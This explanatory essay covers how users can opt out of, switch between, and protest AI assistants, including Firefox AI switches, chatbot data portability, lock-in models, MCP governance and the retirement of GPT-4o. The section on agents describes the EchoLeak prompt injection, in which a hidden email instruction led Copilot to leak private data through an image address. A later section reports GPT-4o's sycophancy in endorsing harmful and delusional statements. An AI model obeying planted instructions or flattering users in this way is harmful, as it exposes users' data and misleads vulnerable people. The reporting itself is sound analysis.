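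Some of the strongest objectors may also have left Firefox before the switch existed. Others may be missing from the count because Firefox lets people turn off the usage reports it sends to Mozilla, and people who do that seem more likely than most to turn off AI as well. Enzor-DeMeo does not explain how Mozilla calculated its percentages.

| Explanation for the 1% | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
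| Contentment: most users like the AI features or don't mind them | Firefox makes a random group choose, with neither option preselected, and most choose to have AI |
| Inertia: many would prefer AI off but never act | A random group starts with AI off, and nearly everyone leaves it off |
| Ignorance: many don't know about the switch | Firefox shows a random group a notice about the switch, and far more of them use it |
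| Departure: objectors had already gone | More users than usual left after the AI announcement, and former users give AI as their reason |
| Undercounting: objectors don't send usage reports | An anonymous survey finds many more people with AI turned off than Mozilla's count does |

Experiments on defaults give good reason to take inertia seriously. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, while 82% stayed as donors when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. Anyone who saw only the first group would have concluded that most people didn't want to donate. Mozilla's figures also come from a single group with a single default, so they could mislead in the same way.

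Defaults don't always matter this much, and a study of search engines is closer to the Firefox case. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop users. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so most users had not stayed with Google merely out of inertia. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. When they changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back.

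A similar experiment with AI features could easily have the same result. If Mozilla made Firefox users choose, most might keep the AI, which would suggest that they are content with it. Many might also be happy without it after browsing with it off for two weeks. People's contentment with a feature is weaker evidence when they have never compared it with an alternative.

Surveys show that people can use AI even if they distrust it. Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading his 1% figure as a sign of affection, and cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used AI chatbots and 59% were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The two figures add up to about 109%, so at least about 9% of adults must be in both groups, and the real overlap is probably larger. Distrusting a company is also different from disliking its features, since a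 person can reasonably doubt Microsoft's motives and still like having Copilot fix her spreadsheet.

Complaints are an unreliable measure of opinion. In a poll that accompanied Singh's article, 64% of respondents wanted fewer AI features and 2% wanted more, but the poll had only 104 votes, from readers who had opened an article about avoiding AI.

Microsoft may have better evidence than Mozilla. Its refund email told subscribers about the Classic plan and offered them money to switch, so most would have known they had the choice. If few switched, that would be fairly good evidence of contentment or inertia. The result would be harder to interpret if many did, since a subscriber might enjoy Copilot and still not think it worth A$50 a year.

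No survey settles the question, and even a best guess based on the figures would overstate what they show, but they do support a narrower point about design.

Three times as many Firefox users turned off particular features as turned off everything, so people who want less AI often want to keep some of it. A switch that 1% of users need is still worth having for them. In a browser with 200 million users, that would be two million people, and the switch would take nothing away from the rest.

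### When the built-in feature is an agent

A user who dislikes an AI summary can ignore it. That works less well with an agent, an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by sorting and answering her mail or buying things through her accounts.

In June 2025 Aim Security described an attack on the business version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. The attacker sends an email with instructions for the AI hidden in ordinary-looking text. When the user later asks Copilot a question, it searches her mail for relevant material, retrieves the email even if she has never opened it, and follows the instructions. Copilot then puts private information into the web address of an image, and her computer sends that information to the attacker when it loads the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

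Someone who never asked Copilot anything would have been safe from EchoLeak. Ignoring an agent that reads each message as it arrives doesn't give the same protection, because the agent runs anyway. A user needs a switch that cuts off the agent's access to her mail, and hiding its button is not enough. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, argues that people should always be able to opt out of AI training, but doing so doesn't cut off this access, since an agent can read a mailbox without anyone training a model on it.

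Turning an agent off also does less to repair the harm. If it has sent a confidential file to the wrong client, turning it off prevents further mistakes but doesn't get the file back. Users need to be able to refuse before the agent acts, through limits on what it may read and which actions need their approval.

Vendors do not always offer such limits. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organization could allow only on-device AI and block anything that sends data elsewhere. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to do this, although organizations can turn off individual features. Proton, a company known for private email, gives its chatbot no access to a user's mail by default, according to Singh, so users have to copy in any message they want help with. This is less convenient, and it would be useless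 to someone who wants an agent to run their inbox.

### People recorded by someone else's AI

The account holder controls all of these switches. Justin Brewer had no account with Otter.ai, whose AI notetaker joins video calls and transcribes them. In August 2025 he sued the company in California, alleging that it had recorded a call he had with an Otter user and used the conversation to train its AI without his consent.

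Brewer had no subscription to cancel and no setting to change. Someone in his position can leave the call, but then they miss the meeting, and if they notice the notetaker after ten minutes, it has already captured those ten minutes. Leaving also puts no pressure on the provider, because the person who left was never a customer, and the person who chose the notetaker is still in the call and still paying for the notetaker.

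She does have voice, and it may work better here than with a large company. The person who chose the notetaker is often a colleague or a friend, who may turn it off if she asks. Asking is harder for a job applicant who has just met the interviewer, or for a patient whose doctor uses AI to write up the appointment, than it is between equals.

The person who wants the AI notetaker may also have good reasons. A deaf colleague may follow the meeting through the transcript, and a doctor who doesn't have to type notes can look at the patient. If any participant could veto the recording, one person's objection could shut another out of the conversation. Asking everyone before the recording starts at least gives them a chance to agree on a compromise, such as a transcript that the host deletes afterward. California and several other US states already require everyone in a confidential conversation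 to agree before anyone records it.

A woman who has turned off every AI feature on her own Mac may still email a friend whose AI assistant reads and summarizes his incoming mail. She usually won't know that it does, and she could avoid it only by not emailing him.

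## Moving from one AI assistant to another

A man whose AI assistant reads his incoming mail can move to another assistant, but the friends who write to him cannot. Suppose he is a freelance translator who has used ChatGPT for a year and wants to switch to Claude. He has several hundred conversations, including one in which he worked out a glossary for his biggest client. ChatGPT has stored notes about him and follows his written instructions on tone and spelling. It can read his calendar, and every Monday it sends him a list of deadlines.

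A ChatGPT user can open a Claude account in minutes, but how much they lose by leaving ChatGPT depends on portability, the ability to take their data, history and settings to another provider in usable form.

### What he can take with him

Most major chatbots let people download their conversations, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), by the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion. Google and Meta also accept chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of what the old assistant remembered. In *ICYMI* (2026), a November notice, Google invites people to import ZIP files and AI-written summaries into Gemini and continue their conversations there.

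Independent guides describe further routes. *Como transferir suas memórias e conversas do ChatGPT para Claude ou Gemini* (Fraga, 2026) covers moving memories and conversations out of ChatGPT. *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026) explains transfers in both directions between ChatGPT and Claude, including Skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of task. The limits vary with the user's plan, device and account. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move as simple for people who know where to look.

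| What the translator has | How he moves it | What he may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Downloads a file and uploads it, if the new assistant accepts one | Old conversations, if the new assistant takes only a summary |
| Stored memory | Asks ChatGPT for a summary and gives it to Claude | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Custom instructions | Copies and pastes the text | Very little |
| Connected accounts | Signs in to each one again from Claude | Any connection that Claude doesn't offer |
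| Automated tasks | Sets up each one again | Time, and perhaps a deadline in the meantime |

He also needs to delete his ChatGPT data and withdraw ChatGPT's access to his calendar. Until he does, OpenAI still holds a year of his conversations and may still be able to see his appointments, so someone who left over privacy would have gained little.

Older kinds of software often made data hard to reuse. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) describes a hypothetical user, Michael, who wants to leave a large music service for a startup. He can download a list of every song he has played, but the startup can't interpret it, and he can't take the "taste profile" that the old service computed from it. A language model can interpret a file like this more easily. *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025), from the nonprofit Data Transfer Initiative, points out that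 companies may no longer need to agree on a shared format if the importing AI can read any format. The group has since written a shared format anyway, a specification for exported AI conversations, which it describes in *AI & Data Portability*.

Losing an assistant that has learned their tastes may matter less than users fear. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They then simulated a system that used each user's tastes to pick the best of ten models' answers. It beat the best single model 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system that used only the question. Describing the user's tastes in the best single model's instructions worked about as well, winning 68% of the time on a smaller set of questions.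 A system that had to learn a user's tastes from scratch closed more than half of the gap between the two selection systems after 40 choices.

So a paragraph of instructions might transfer much of what an assistant has learned about style. The preferences were for things like length, tables and links, and the win rates are predictions from a statistical model. However, Claude could not guess the translator's glossary from 40 choices, and a file cannot transfer the attachment that some people feel to a particular model.

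In a March 2025 Bloomberg Law article, Frazier and Skrmetti accused AI labs of trying to stop users from taking their profiles elsewhere and urged states to require "free and frictionless movement" between models. The import tools have since made part of that complaint outdated. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) still raises concerns about companies "trapping users in online services by their own data," because doing so is profitable. Companies benefit from making it easy to switch to their own assistants, but not from helping users leave.

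### How often people switch

Developers who build software on AI models often switch between them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, so they can try a rival model without rebuilding the connection. In December 2025 the ten most popular models accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic peaked at half of all usage early in the year, Google passed 40% by mid-year, and xAI then took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. A later journal article with the same title, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also finds frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them.

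Exit works about as well for developers on OpenRouter as it does for anyone. They can compare many models on their own tasks, and a company that falls behind loses their business within weeks. But they have chosen a service made for switching, so they are probably more willing to switch than most people. Some of the switching is also between models from the same company. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of the usage that model gained came from older Sonnet models.

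Demirer and colleagues found less movement among firms that buy AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of those firms concentrated over 90% of their usage in one model. These figures are weak evidence of how often firms leave a provider, because nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

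Businesses may be finding it easier to switch between AI models. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports on software that picks a model for each request, which makes the models interchangeable and could reduce the labs' profits.

Consumers fall somewhere in between. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for the company Profound. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had more than one assistant and took this as a sign of low switching costs. But its respondents were unusually keen on technology, and Zou's figures suggest that many more people have a second assistant than rely on it.

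Zou also found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Some of that gap must exist because people who trust Claude are more likely to choose it. But if some of it comes from experience using Claude, people who have never tried a rival assistant are judging it by reputation, and may stay with their current one because they don't know enough about the alternative.

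### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

During the QuitGPT campaign of early 2026, many consumers had the same reason to leave ChatGPT on the same day. Sensor Tower recorded a jump in uninstalls after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but its figures for daily users are more modest than the "unprecedented consumer exodus" that IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* described. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday, February 28, and by another 5% on Sunday, which left them only 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

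Claude's gains were more visible. On March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, and its in-app subscription revenue had risen by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. Sensor Tower mentions a new tool for importing memories as a possible reason people were willing to pay. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's, so a large influx of users for Anthropic could be a small loss for OpenAI.

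OpenAI kept the deal but promised to add the limits on domestic surveillance. If the departures helped prompt this promise, they may have mattered more as a warning than as lost revenue.

### Why a better assistant may not be worth the move

Users can be slow to leave even when moving is fairly easy. In an experiment within Zou's survey, people chose between hypothetical plans, and their choices implied that they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. Suppose the translator values this equally, finds an assistant that offers it, and counts the work of moving as an $80 cost. The benefit would take just over seven months to exceed that cost. If he expects his current provider to match the offer within six months, he would gain at most $67.20 by moving, so he stays.

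Rapid progress in AI may discourage people from switching assistants when switching takes an afternoon, because today's best assistant might not be the best for long. A developer who can change models in a minute doesn't need to weigh this, so rapid progress encourages them to switch.

Economists have studied how companies treat customers like the translator. A common pattern is "invest then harvest". A firm offers generous terms to attract people, then treats them worse once leaving is hard. Free import tools fit the first stage. In the second, the firm could raise its prices, but it could also put less effort into safety.

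### A model of lock-in and safety

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes how that could happen when an organization buys AI. For example, a hospital might use a company's system to summarize patient records. The hospital chooses the system, but any mistakes affect the patients.

The company first chooses how open its system is to inspection, *t*, and how much work to put into preventing harm, *e*. The hospital buys the system if *t* reaches a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it, *m*. More openness and more monitoring both raise the chance that a harmful mistake leaves usable evidence. With that evidence, a regulator can fine the company and the hospital can recover part of its loss.

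In Burnat and Davidson's example, the hospital recovers 1/(1 + *s*) of its loss from a mistake, where *s* is the switching cost. If a mistake costs the hospital $100,000 and *s* is 1, it recovers $50,000 with good evidence. If *s* is 9, it recovers only $10,000 with the same evidence, because the company knows the hospital can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere. Monitoring takes staff and money, so a hospital that can do little with what it finds will monitor less.

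The company anticipates this and never goes beyond the minimum openness, since more would be expensive and increase its risk of fines. It also does less to prevent harm, because weaker monitoring means fewer fines. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the company passes every visible check while preventing less harm than would be best for society.

In the example the chance of harm is 0.6 − *e*, the minimum openness is 0.2, and the other quantities are set to 1. The two choices then have to satisfy these equations:

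*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*)

The hospital monitors until the cost of a little more effort equals the additional money it expects to recover. The company prevents harm until the cost of a little more prevention equals the additional savings in expected fines. With *s* = 1, the solution is *m* = 0.10 and *e* = 0.33. To check, exp(−0.30) = 0.74, so *e* = 1 − 0.74/1.10 = 0.33 and *m* = 0.27 × 0.74/2 = 0.10.

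| Situation | Share of loss recovered with evidence | Monitoring, *m* | Prevention, *e* | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is very hard (*s* = 9) | 10% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier (*s* = 1) | 50% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is free (*s* = 0) | 100% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Switching is very hard, with strong independent audits | 10% | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

In the model, making it easier to switch cuts the chance of harm by about a quarter, from 37% to 27%. Even if switching is free, the chance of harm is still 21%. Independent audits reduce harm more because they expose the company to fines whether or not the hospital is watching. If audits add 0.42 to that exposure, the company prevents all harm even when the hospital is thoroughly locked in.

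These results depend heavily on Burnat and Davidson's assumptions. They chose the formula for recovery and the value of every quantity, and they describe the example as illustrative rather than fitted to data. They assume that the audits in the last row are independent, but real auditors may depend on the company for access or want to keep its business. Switching costs matter in the model because they weaken the hospital's complaints, as in Clark, Golder and Golder's game. The model has only one AI company, which the hospital never leaves, so the company never loses sales to a rival. The evidence from OpenRouter suggests that lost sales matter a good deal in practice.

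Researchers have measured how quickly usage moves between models, how many firms rely mainly on one, and how many consumers use several. None of this shows that locked-in customers monitor less or that their suppliers take less care as a result. A firm that sends 95% of its requests to one model may be locked in or may prefer that model. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing their idea by comparing organizations whose systems are more or less tightly tied to one supplier, though these organizations may also differ in how risky their work is.

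### Protocols that connect agents to services

An assistant that only answers questions is easier to replace than one that books trains and files invoices, because the second needs a working connection to each service. A shared protocol can make these connections reusable. The main such protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months. If the translator's invoicing program supports MCP, it can in principle work with Claude as well as ChatGPT, and he only has to give permission again.

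Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, warn that a protocol can also keep users from leaving, depending on who controls it. They compare four older technologies that acted for users: ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters.

Ad blockers show both the value and the limits of being able to switch products. Volunteers kept public lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy a list and change it. In 2019 Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions, which limited how many blocking rules an extension could use and made the browser, rather than the extension, apply them. Google cited security and speed, and developers still argue over how much blocking power was lost. Chrome could no longer run the volunteers' lists in full. Firefox kept the older system, so people who cared could switch browsers, but this did not change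 the rules for everyone still using Chrome.

As spam filters got much better for most people, outsiders lost their say in how the filters worked. Early blocklists had fairly open criteria, and senders could contest being listed. Large email providers later trained filters on data that only they had, and a small organization whose messages go to spam may now have no way to find out why. Recommendation platforms controlled the data and the ranking from the start, so users never had real alternatives. Existing rules on serving clients' interests applied to automated financial advisers and gave people some grounds for complaint, but many investors stayed with the default portfolio.

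Gamba and colleagues see signs of the same pattern in MCP. Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose governing board consists of large member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but organizations that represent users have no formal standing and no way to appeal a decision. Most people also use agents that run on a provider's computers, and the provider decides which services they may contact.

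Four cases chosen for comparison can't show that MCP will go the same way. The spam case also has a simpler explanation, since the new filters worked better. MCP is openly licensed, so anyone can run their own version, and the companies on its board are competitors with reason to stop any one of them from closing it. Their rivalry protects the companies more reliably than it protects users, because all of them might be content with a rule that makes it harder for customers to leave.

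### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The owner of a messaging service can close it to other companies' assistants, as Meta did with WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant. For services already on WhatsApp, the ban took effect on January 15, 2026. OpenAI, which said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, withdrew it, and Microsoft withdrew Copilot. ChatGPT users could link their WhatsApp conversations to an account. People had used Copilot on WhatsApp without signing in, so they had no account to move their history to.

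Meta argued that it had built WhatsApp's business service for companies to talk to their customers, and that chatbots put a heavy load on the service. People could still use ChatGPT through its own app. But Meta AI stayed in WhatsApp, and people who wanted an assistant in the app they already used all day no longer had an alternative to it.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had put its own assistant into WhatsApp. In November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case for the rest of the European Economic Area that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order a similar suspension. In March Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year, for a fee. By then, neither authority had made a final finding that Meta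 broke the law.

With a fee, people could still switch to a rival assistant, but switching would be expensive. A rival that pays for each message has to recover the money from its users or absorb the loss, while Meta pays nobody to offer Meta AI. ICLE points out that Meta AI has a tiny share of the chatbot market. This is a good reason to doubt that the ban would have crushed ChatGPT, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would have crushed a small company that reaches most of its users through WhatsApp.

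### What European law lets people take

If the translator lives in the EU, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives him the right to get the personal data he provided to a company in a common, machine-readable format and pass it to another company. He can also have the first company send it directly if this is technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes his data by automated means on the basis of his consent or a contract.

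European data protection authorities interpret the data a person has "provided" to include what a company observes while the person uses its service, but not what the company infers from those observations. The right to data portability therefore covers a user's messages to ChatGPT. It probably doesn't cover a note in which ChatGPT concludes that the user is anxious about money, although the user can ask to see that note under a separate right of access. The import tools that companies offer voluntarily may transfer more of a user's profile than the law requires.

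The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. Companies designated by the European Commission must give users free, continuous access to the data those users supply or generate on the designated services. Burnat and Davidson note that these duties were not designed specifically for AI.

The hospital would rely instead on the Data Act, whose rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. Switching charges are due to be banned from January 12, 2027. The hospital can take its own data but not the provider's trade secrets, and no law can make another company's model respond in the same way to the prompts the hospital has tested. Staff would have to test the new system before trusting it with patient records, which could easily take longer than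 moving the files.

### Agents that do the switching

AI may soon do much of this work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will handle the whole switch wherever success is easy to check, such as by confirming that all the data arrived. Lock-in that came only from the labor of moving would then disappear. It would remain where a company won't export valuable context, or where switching requires coordination with people who refuse to move. An agent could transfer the translator's glossary and set up his Monday list again in minutes, but it couldn't make his biggest client leave a workspace that runs only on ChatGPT.

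If this is right, the $80 in the translator's calculation could fall to almost nothing, and he could change assistants about as freely as a developer on OpenRouter. The argument is plausible for files and settings, which agents already handle well.

A user who wants help moving from ChatGPT to Claude needs an agent that works for them. Either assistant could help, but OpenAI would rather keep the user, and Anthropic would like them to switch and has no reason to mention a third assistant that would suit them better. Each company also decides which outside services its agent can reach. An agent can easily confirm that 300 conversations arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the new assistant is safer.

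An agent that holds enough information to move everything for a person may also become the hardest system for them to leave. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) supports letting people combine their data from many platforms and use it through their own agent. It acknowledges that this currently means sending all the data to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would then see a person's whole digital life, while each platform had seen only part of it. It proposes keeping the data and the agent on the person's own device and using the cloud only as a fallback. The translator could then change the model behind his agent without moving his history.

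## The retirement of GPT-4o and the users who protested

Many ChatGPT users wanted to keep using GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it. They could easily cancel their subscriptions, but that would not bring the model back.

### Two withdrawals

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from its launch in May 2024 until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI gave users no notice period. According to that day's release notes, quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, old conversations would open in GPT-5. At the GPT-5 launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

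A day later Sam Altman wrote that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer it (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). By August 12 every paying user could choose the model again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that OpenAI would give people "a heads up" if it ever retired GPT-4o.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Business and education customers could use it for seven more weeks inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept it longer through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other companies' software. OpenAI plans to shut down the last versions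 there on January 14, 2027.

The 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o could still be hundreds of thousands of people, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. They had to pay at least $20 a month and pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. *Save GPT-4o*, a users' petition, objects that people on the free plan could not choose it. If one ChatGPT user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. That is still a small share, but the experiments on defaults suggest that others may have preferred GPT-4o without opening the submenu.

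### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026) and Wu both examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers the nine days around the first withdrawal. Wu followed the protest for eight months, through the second withdrawal.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,482 in English, including replies | 61,846 in 38 languages, without replies |
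| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Period | August 6–14, 2025 | August 1, 2025, to March 31, 2026 |
| Coding | Two people read every post and applied ten codes | GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, applied Wu's categories |
| Agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.93 on average between the two people | 0.52 to 0.80 between one person and a majority of five models, for the main reasons in 200 posts |

Lai found that about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it in other ways, mostly for work. About 6% did both, and 59% fit none of the ten codes. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

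Lai also tested whether people who felt deprived of a choice protested differently. A program searched each post for words about losing a choice, and separately for words about rights, consent and having a say. Of the posts that mentioned a lost choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Language about grief and friendship did not clearly differ between the two groups. Among posts with the strongest wording about lost choice, such as "forced," the share using the language of rights was 51.6%, but there were only 31 of these. Lai takes this as a sign that losing the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The two word lists don't overlap, but both concern choice, so some association was likely in any case.

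Wu found 57,419 posts with enough text to interpret, and about 40% of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Trust and the relationship came up in 37% of those, the model's conversational style in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equal replacement in 28%. Nearly half of all the posts made a demand. In 46% of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself and answer for its decisions. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only 1% they asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

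Neither sample represents GPT-4o's users as a whole. People who had got used to GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o, and a few committed users can write many of a hashtag's posts. The average account posted about four times in Lai's sample and ten times in Wu's. People may also exaggerate their feelings for an audience. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, so the figures for demands could change.

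### A companion that users could not take elsewhere

Lai explains the protest in Hirschman's terms, and argues that exit was closed to users because they had built their work or studies around ChatGPT, and because of what they believed the companion was. On the second point, Lai draws on a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Some Soulmate users rebuilt their companion on another service because they thought it could be moved. Others thought it existed only in that app, and mourned it as if it had died.

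The people posting under #keep4o mostly resembled the mourners. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. Even the best import tool can't help someone who believes this, because Claude could receive every conversation she had with Rui and still not be Rui. Voice was the only response left to her, and Lai thinks this is why the posts so often made demands.

Few posts in Lai's sample described moving to another service, and alternatives were the main theme of only 2.3% of Wu's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who had given up GPT-4o were less likely to post under a hashtag for keeping it. Lai quotes one post: "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." A better test would follow a sample of GPT-4o users after the withdrawal and compare what they believed about their companion with whether they left.

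The belief also removed only one function of exit, which is escape. Rui's friend could not escape her loss by leaving ChatGPT, but she could stop paying for it. In early 2026 some users posted screenshots of their canceled subscriptions, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Their threat to leave was credible, in the sense of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, if they preferred no assistant to GPT-5.

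### The case against GPT-4o and the case for it

OpenAI said publicly that it was retiring GPT-4o because most people had moved to GPT-5.2, users could now adjust the warmth of newer models, and dropping old models would let it focus on the ones most people used. Its announcement includes no figure for the cost of running GPT-4o. OpenAI kept running the model for developers, so expense alone is a weak explanation, although keeping a model in ChatGPT may take staff time whenever the product changes.

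In private, OpenAI officials also gave safety as a reason. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found GPT-4o's harms hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and in at least one case killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says that most involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would probably account for many of these cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

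The evidence is better for a specific fault, sycophancy, which means flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the ones they preferred, and people tend to like being agreed with. An update in April 2025 made the model endorse harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The Journal reports that the earlier version was still sycophantic, and that OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big increases in ChatGPT's daily users. Market discipline was working in a sense, since OpenAI gained users by giving people the answers they chose, but it didn't help people who needed someone to disagree with them.

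Many users were grateful for the same warmth. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. *Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition, argues that neurodivergent people relied on the model as assistive technology. These accounts and the lawsuits can both be true, because a model could easily help one lonely person and harm another by behaving in the same way. Neither posts nor court cases can show which happened more often.

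The protest over GPT-4o's retirement can't by itself distinguish dependence from benefit, since patients also protest when they lose a good doctor. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the protest was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users.

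### Why the protest worked only once

Posting in Wu's sample reached its highest level around the retirement in February 2026, exceeding the August peak. As far as post counts can show, the second protest's failure was not due to fewer people speaking up.

A more likely reason is that OpenAI had learned how little it would lose. In August it had just removed the default model and could not know how many people would leave. Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. In Clark, Golder and Golder's account, a government that doesn't know who could leave may give in to everyone. Bringing GPT-4o back as an option gave OpenAI five months of data on who wanted it. The submenu and the monthly fee helped keep usage low, so the data partly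 reflected OpenAI's own design.

The replacement, GPT-5, had also improved by January. On its first day, the software that chooses which version of the model should answer broke down, and Altman wrote that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Some people who complained that week may have wanted a working product more than they wanted GPT-4o.

Legal risk had grown in the meantime. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers say their cases pushed OpenAI to act, though they have an interest in saying so. The timing is consistent with their claim, but OpenAI had first tried to retire the model before most of the suits were filed, and it left GPT-4o in the API afterward.

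Two weeks' notice may have helped OpenAI a little. It was short, but it kept Turley's promise, and users could no longer complain that the model had vanished overnight. The committed protesters still posted more than ever.

Most plausibly, OpenAI had less to lose by refusing in February (a lower *L* in the game) and more to lose by giving in. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change mattered, because both happened between the same two protests.

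### What could replace a withdrawn model

The protesters' demands have shrunk. According to 量子位, they first wanted GPT-4o back, then wanted OpenAI to publish it, and by July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group was asking for at least a promise not to delete it. The smaller demands have not been more popular. A petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures in October 2026, while *Save GPT-4o*, a petition for OpenAI to publish the model for research, had 472.

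Notice gives a business time to test the new model on its own work before relying on it, and gives someone attached to a companion time to end things deliberately. Some companion apps discourage goodbyes, but one GPT-4o user complained in August, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." OpenAI has since given longer notice in ChatGPT, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. For the API, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, though its schedule gives the last GPT-4o versions only three months. A safety exception is necessary because a model that feeds someone's delusions keeps doing so during the notice period, but the exception also lets the company decide alone when notice doesn't apply.

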